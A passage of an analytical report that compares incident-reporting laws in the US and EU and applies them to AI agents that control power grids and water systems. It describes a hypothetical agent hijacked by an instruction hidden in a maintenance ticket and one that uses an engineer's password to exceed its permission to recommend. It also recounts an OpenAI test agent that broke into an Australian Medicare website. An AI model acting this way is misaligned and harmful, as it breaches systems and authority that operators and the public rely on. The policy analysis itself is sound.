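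| NIS 2: medium and large operators, and critical entities | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later | National cyber team or regulator | Yes, through national laws |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive: critical entities | An incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could | 24 hours, then a detailed report within a month | National authority | Ten months after the government notifies the operator |
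| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers | A product flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident affecting a product | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report later | National cyber team and ENISA | Since 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk AI | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority | For infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 |
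| SB 53: developers of the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's emergency services office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act: large AI developers | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

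Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so for infrastructure it takes effect when the AI Act's other postponed rules do. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code suggests reporting within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

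A short deadline doesn't guarantee an early report, because different rules start the clock at different moments. The one-hour deadline in OE-417 runs from the physical event, while the one in CIP-008-6 runs from when the company determines that it has suffered a reportable attack, which could be months after the break-in. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the investigation took more than three months, so an operator required to report only confirmed attacks would have filed its first report in spring.

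### Why CIRCIA still isn't in force

SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to two attacks. In 2020, investigators discovered that spies had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many government agencies and companies used. In 2021, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. The government had relied on victims to volunteer information, so it did not know everyone who had been affected.

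The president signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022, but the Act left CISA to decide which organisations and incidents it would cover. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and then missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay. CISA set a new target of September 2026, missed it, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October.

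MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the CIRCIA rule was still under review on 11 November, and its effective date was unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. It also describes the 2024 proposal as though it were the final text, but CISA may have changed it. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, points out that the government hasn't released the new draft.

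Bulk power companies must already notify CISA of incidents under CIP-008-6. Infosecurity Magazine overlooks them when it reports that only federal civilian agencies have to do so for now. Most other organisations can choose whether to report. CISA introduced a more detailed form for them on 9 November, with questions about malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques and insider threats. A mistake by an operator's own AI agent doesn't fit any of those categories well.

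### What CISA proposed to count

CISA (2024) proposed that an organisation should report a cyber incident if it leads to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or network, including OT
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of the organisation's operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial processes or deliver goods and services
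- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, cloud provider or similar company

The second result doesn't require an injury. If an intruder at a waterworks made a chemical release noticeably more likely, the company would probably have to report it even if nothing leaked. Ransomware that locked operators out of a factory's control system would also count, but a website outage of a few minutes normally wouldn't.

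CIRCIA requires a report only if an incident actually produces a reportable result. If a hijacked agent tried to open a power line and the solver check refused the command, the blocked command alone wouldn't require a report under CIRCIA. It might require one under CIP-008-6, which covers attempts. CISA would therefore hear about some failed attacks on the grid but not about similar failed attacks on a waterworks or chemical plant.

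CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). But the proposal's specific test for water systems covers only those that serve more than 3,300 people. Braham is smaller than that, so it would probably not have had to report the attack on its water plant.

### One blackout, two causes

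Suppose an American power company lets an AI agent switch transmission lines. At 14:00 on a Tuesday, the agent opens a line, and the power shifts to a neighbouring line, which overloads and disconnects. A district of 100,000 customers loses 320 megawatts of supply until 17:00.

In the first version, the agent was hijacked. At 10:00 on Wednesday, staff find an instruction hidden in a maintenance ticket and conclude that an intruder put it there. In the second version, staff establish at 10:00 on Wednesday that nobody interfered. The agent had permission to switch the line and misread an ordinary ticket.

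| Duty | Deadline after a hijack | Deadline after an honest error |
|---|---|---|
| OE-417 | Tuesday, 15:00 | Tuesday, 15:00 |
| EOP-004 | End of Wednesday's working day | End of Wednesday's working day |
| CIP-008-6 | Wednesday, 11:00 | No report |
| CIRCIA, if the proposal were in force | Saturday, 10:00 | No report |

The table assumes that the agent runs on a high- or medium-impact system and that nobody suspected an attack before Wednesday. CISA would not let a company wait for proof, so if the staff had reasonable grounds to believe at 16:00 on Tuesday that someone had hijacked the agent, the 72 hours would end at 16:00 on Friday. If the intruder demanded a ransom and the company paid at noon on Thursday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Friday.

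OE-417 and EOP-004 apply in the same way in both versions because the district loses 320 megawatts in each. CIP-008-6 covers malicious acts and suspicious events. An unexplained switching command might look suspicious on Tuesday evening, but not once the staff know the agent misread a ticket.

CIRCIA's proposed definition is narrower still, because it covers only incidents that actually jeopardise a computer system, or information on it, "without lawful authority". The company gave the agent authority to open lines, so a mistaken use of that authority probably doesn't count. CISA says that a company that knows the cause must report only if someone acted without authority. If the company doesn't know the cause, it must report if it reasonably believes that someone may have done so.

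### The same blackout in Europe

A European power company would have much the same deadlines in both versions, because NIS 2 defines an incident by its effect on data and services and calls for operators to prepare for human error and system failures as well as attacks. If the company realised at 14:00 on Tuesday how serious the blackout was, its early warning would be due by 14:00 on Wednesday and its fuller report by 14:00 on Friday. The early warning has to indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act, so the company can report before it has confirmed the cause and correct its account later. If the government has designated the company as a critical entity, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive also requires a report within 24 hours, whatever the cause.

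If an attacker hijacked an agent that a company had sold as a product, the Cyber Resilience Act could require that manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that the attacker was exploiting a flaw in the product. This duty wouldn't normally apply if the agent had simply misread a ticket.

From December 2027, Article 73 of the AI Act could require a report about the agent itself in both versions, because it covers malfunctions as well as other incidents. The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. A three-hour blackout is serious, but hard to call irreversible unless it ruins equipment. If a patient died because a home ventilator lost power, as happened in Spain, the ten-day limit would apply. Without deaths, serious injuries or serious damage to property, the provider might not have to report at all.

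Article 73 also largely exempts providers that have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. A power company that builds its own agent and already reports under NIS 2 might not have to report separately on the AI. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the authority that supervises AI may not learn that an agent caused a blackout.

The developer of the underlying language model might not have to report either. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. It also includes harm from a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. An afternoon's power cut in one district would normally fall far short. Even if somebody died, a lawyer could argue that an agent misreading a ticket was a mistake rather than a loss of control.

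### Mistakes that no federal agency would hear about

In the American example, the Department of Energy and NERC would learn of the honest error because the blackout was large. Suppose instead that the agent had blacked out the town served by two transmission lines, which uses 120 megawatts, and that the town has 40,000 customers. That outage would be below all the OE-417 and EOP-004 thresholds in the table. CIP-008-6 and CIRCIA wouldn't require a report of an honest error either. The state's utility regulator might ask about the outage, but possibly no federal agency would hear of it.

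One such error might not matter much, but if a supplier sold the same agent to 30 utilities and it made the same mistake at each, the towns would lose 3,600 megawatts in total, though no utility's loss would reach 300. The supplier might be the only company able to see that the same mistake had happened at all 30.

Even reports on large blackouts may contain little about AI. OE-417 and EOP-004 predate these agents, and a company could truthfully describe the cause as a switching error without mentioning that software made the decision. Water utilities have no national equivalent of OE-417 for reporting physical effects. If an agent mistakenly let a tank overflow, the utility would have little reason to tell a federal agency unless the water became unsafe.

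It is less clear whether an incident must be reported if an agent exceeds its permissions. Imagine that the power company allowed the agent only to recommend switching, but the agent found an engineer's password and opened the line itself. The command would be unauthorised even though nobody had attacked the company. In a similar example from CISA, an employee gains administrator access that they shouldn't have, which could be reportable if it caused enough disruption. The agent's action probably should be reportable on the same condition, but the final rule would need to settle this.

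Congress wrote CIRCIA mainly to help the government track attackers, which is a reason to leave honest mistakes out of it. Computers often fail for ordinary reasons, and if companies had to report every faulty update that stopped a factory, CISA would receive many reports that didn't help it warn anyone about an intruder.

However, people sometimes wrongly call an incident an honest mistake. The staff at the smaller Polish heat plant blamed a contractor, and if they had reported only what they believed to be an attack, investigators might never have looked into it. CISA's exemption applies only when the company knows the cause with certainty. Some cases like this one should therefore still be reported, but not those where the company is certain of the wrong cause.

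A rule based on physical effects would avoid most of this problem. CISA could require a report whenever software, including an AI agent, sends a command that causes a serious outage, injury or spill, regardless of who was responsible. Few operators seem to let agents command equipment yet, so the rule probably wouldn't produce many extra reports at first.

### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website doesn't control any equipment, but the case shows how long a warning can take when the company responsible for an agent isn't the victim.

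OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got around the restrictions on the Medicare site, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

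OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said its investigation would examine why.

The dates below come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) for events up to OpenAI's email, and from Information Age for later events. Information Age dates the break-in to 19 June because it was already the next morning in Australia.

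| Period in 2026 | Days | State of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 | Nobody had noticed the break-in |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI knew but hadn't told the Australian government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The news was travelling from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI had found the break-in during a review of billions of agent runs, so it may well have had many suspicious cases to check. But it could have sent a provisional warning and corrected it later. During the 30 days, someone else might have found the same weakness in the website.

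The government was also slow. OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, looked at it for almost 36 hours. Staff then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. Albanese called the way OpenAI notified the government unacceptable, which is fair, but an agency that invites security warnings should also read them promptly.

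A 72-hour deadline starting on 11 August would have brought the notice forward by 27 days, to 14 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when nobody knew about the incident. Monitoring would therefore have saved more time than a reporting law, though OpenAI would have benefited from both.

None of the laws in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. CIRCIA puts the duty on the organisation that suffers the incident, which in this case didn't know about it. SB 53 was already in force, but nobody was hurt and the break-in fell far short of its definition of a catastrophe. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to notify California, not the agency with the weak website. A water company could likewise be left uninformed if a developer's agent changed something on its controller during a test.

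Australia set up a taskforce to examine the case, including whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether existing law is adequate. Information Age expects the case to strengthen the government's plans for AI safety legislation in 2027. A useful provision would require developers to warn an organisation directly within days of finding evidence that their agent broke into its systems.

### How much should companies disclose, and how soon?

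The main argument for early reports is that they can protect the next victim. MeriTalk quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection." The July 2026 attacks on American water systems spread beyond Minnesota within about a day, so a town that used all of CIRCIA's 72 hours would have reported too late to help many other victims. A phone call on the first afternoon might have persuaded other towns to take their controllers off the internet.

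But that is also when operators are busiest. A small utility may have only one person who understands its control system, and that person can't restart the pumps while filling in a form. Many of the companies and associations that commented before CISA wrote its proposal wanted the 72-hour report to contain only essential information. Some wanted reporting limited to confirmed incidents or actual harm. Others warned that reports could swamp CISA, although at least one commenter argued that a narrow rule would give the agency an incomplete picture.

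According to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024), CISA expected the rule to cost government and industry more than $2.6 billion by 2033 and to produce over 200,000 reports. That is about $13,000 per report, or about $8,000 for each covered organisation. Besides filing reports, the total includes costs such as learning the rules, preserving records and running the system at CISA. The benefit is harder to estimate because nobody can count the attacks that a warning prevents.

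Duplicate reports are the easiest part of the burden to reduce. In the hijack example, the American power company would have to notify the Department of Energy, NERC, E-ISAC and CISA, and would have to report to CISA twice, once under CIP-008-6 and once under CIRCIA. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2024) criticised the proposed CIRCIA rule for adding duties without harmonising the existing ones. The rule would accept a report to another federal agency in place of the CIRCIA report if it contains substantially similar information and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. How much work this saves depends on how many agreements CISA signs.

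National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this until the government publishes the text. The electricity sector already has a modest precedent, as a company can send NERC its OE-417 form instead of writing a separate EOP-004 report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar simplification, a single online entry point for reports under several EU laws.

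Another objection is that disclosure can help attackers. A public statement that names a vulnerable controller may lead other attackers to it before the owner installs a fix, which can take months in a plant. It can also alert an intruder that the company has noticed the break-in, giving them time to destroy evidence. Australian officials faced this problem in September, when they worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare break-in before the government was ready.

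This is a good argument against publishing immediately, but a much weaker one against reporting confidentially to the government. CIRCIA exempts the reports it requires from public records requests, and the Cyber Resilience Act allows national cyber teams to delay sharing sensitive details in exceptional cases. Companies that report voluntarily to CISA can also ask it to protect the information from disclosure.

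Confidential reports are still a valuable target for attackers. In January 2024, intruders broke into a CISA system that held security information about American chemical plants. CISA said it found no evidence that they had taken the data, but companies could reasonably hesitate to send the agency network diagrams after that. An early report doesn't need diagrams, because the time, the equipment affected, the physical result and a phone number would usually be enough for CISA to warn others and ask for more details.

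The European system of a brief warning followed by a fuller report suits this approach better than a single 72-hour deadline. It gives operators time to investigate without leaving their neighbours uninformed, and a small utility could make the first report by phone. CIRCIA's supplemental reports let a company add and correct details later, but under the proposal, most operators wouldn't have to report anything on the first day.
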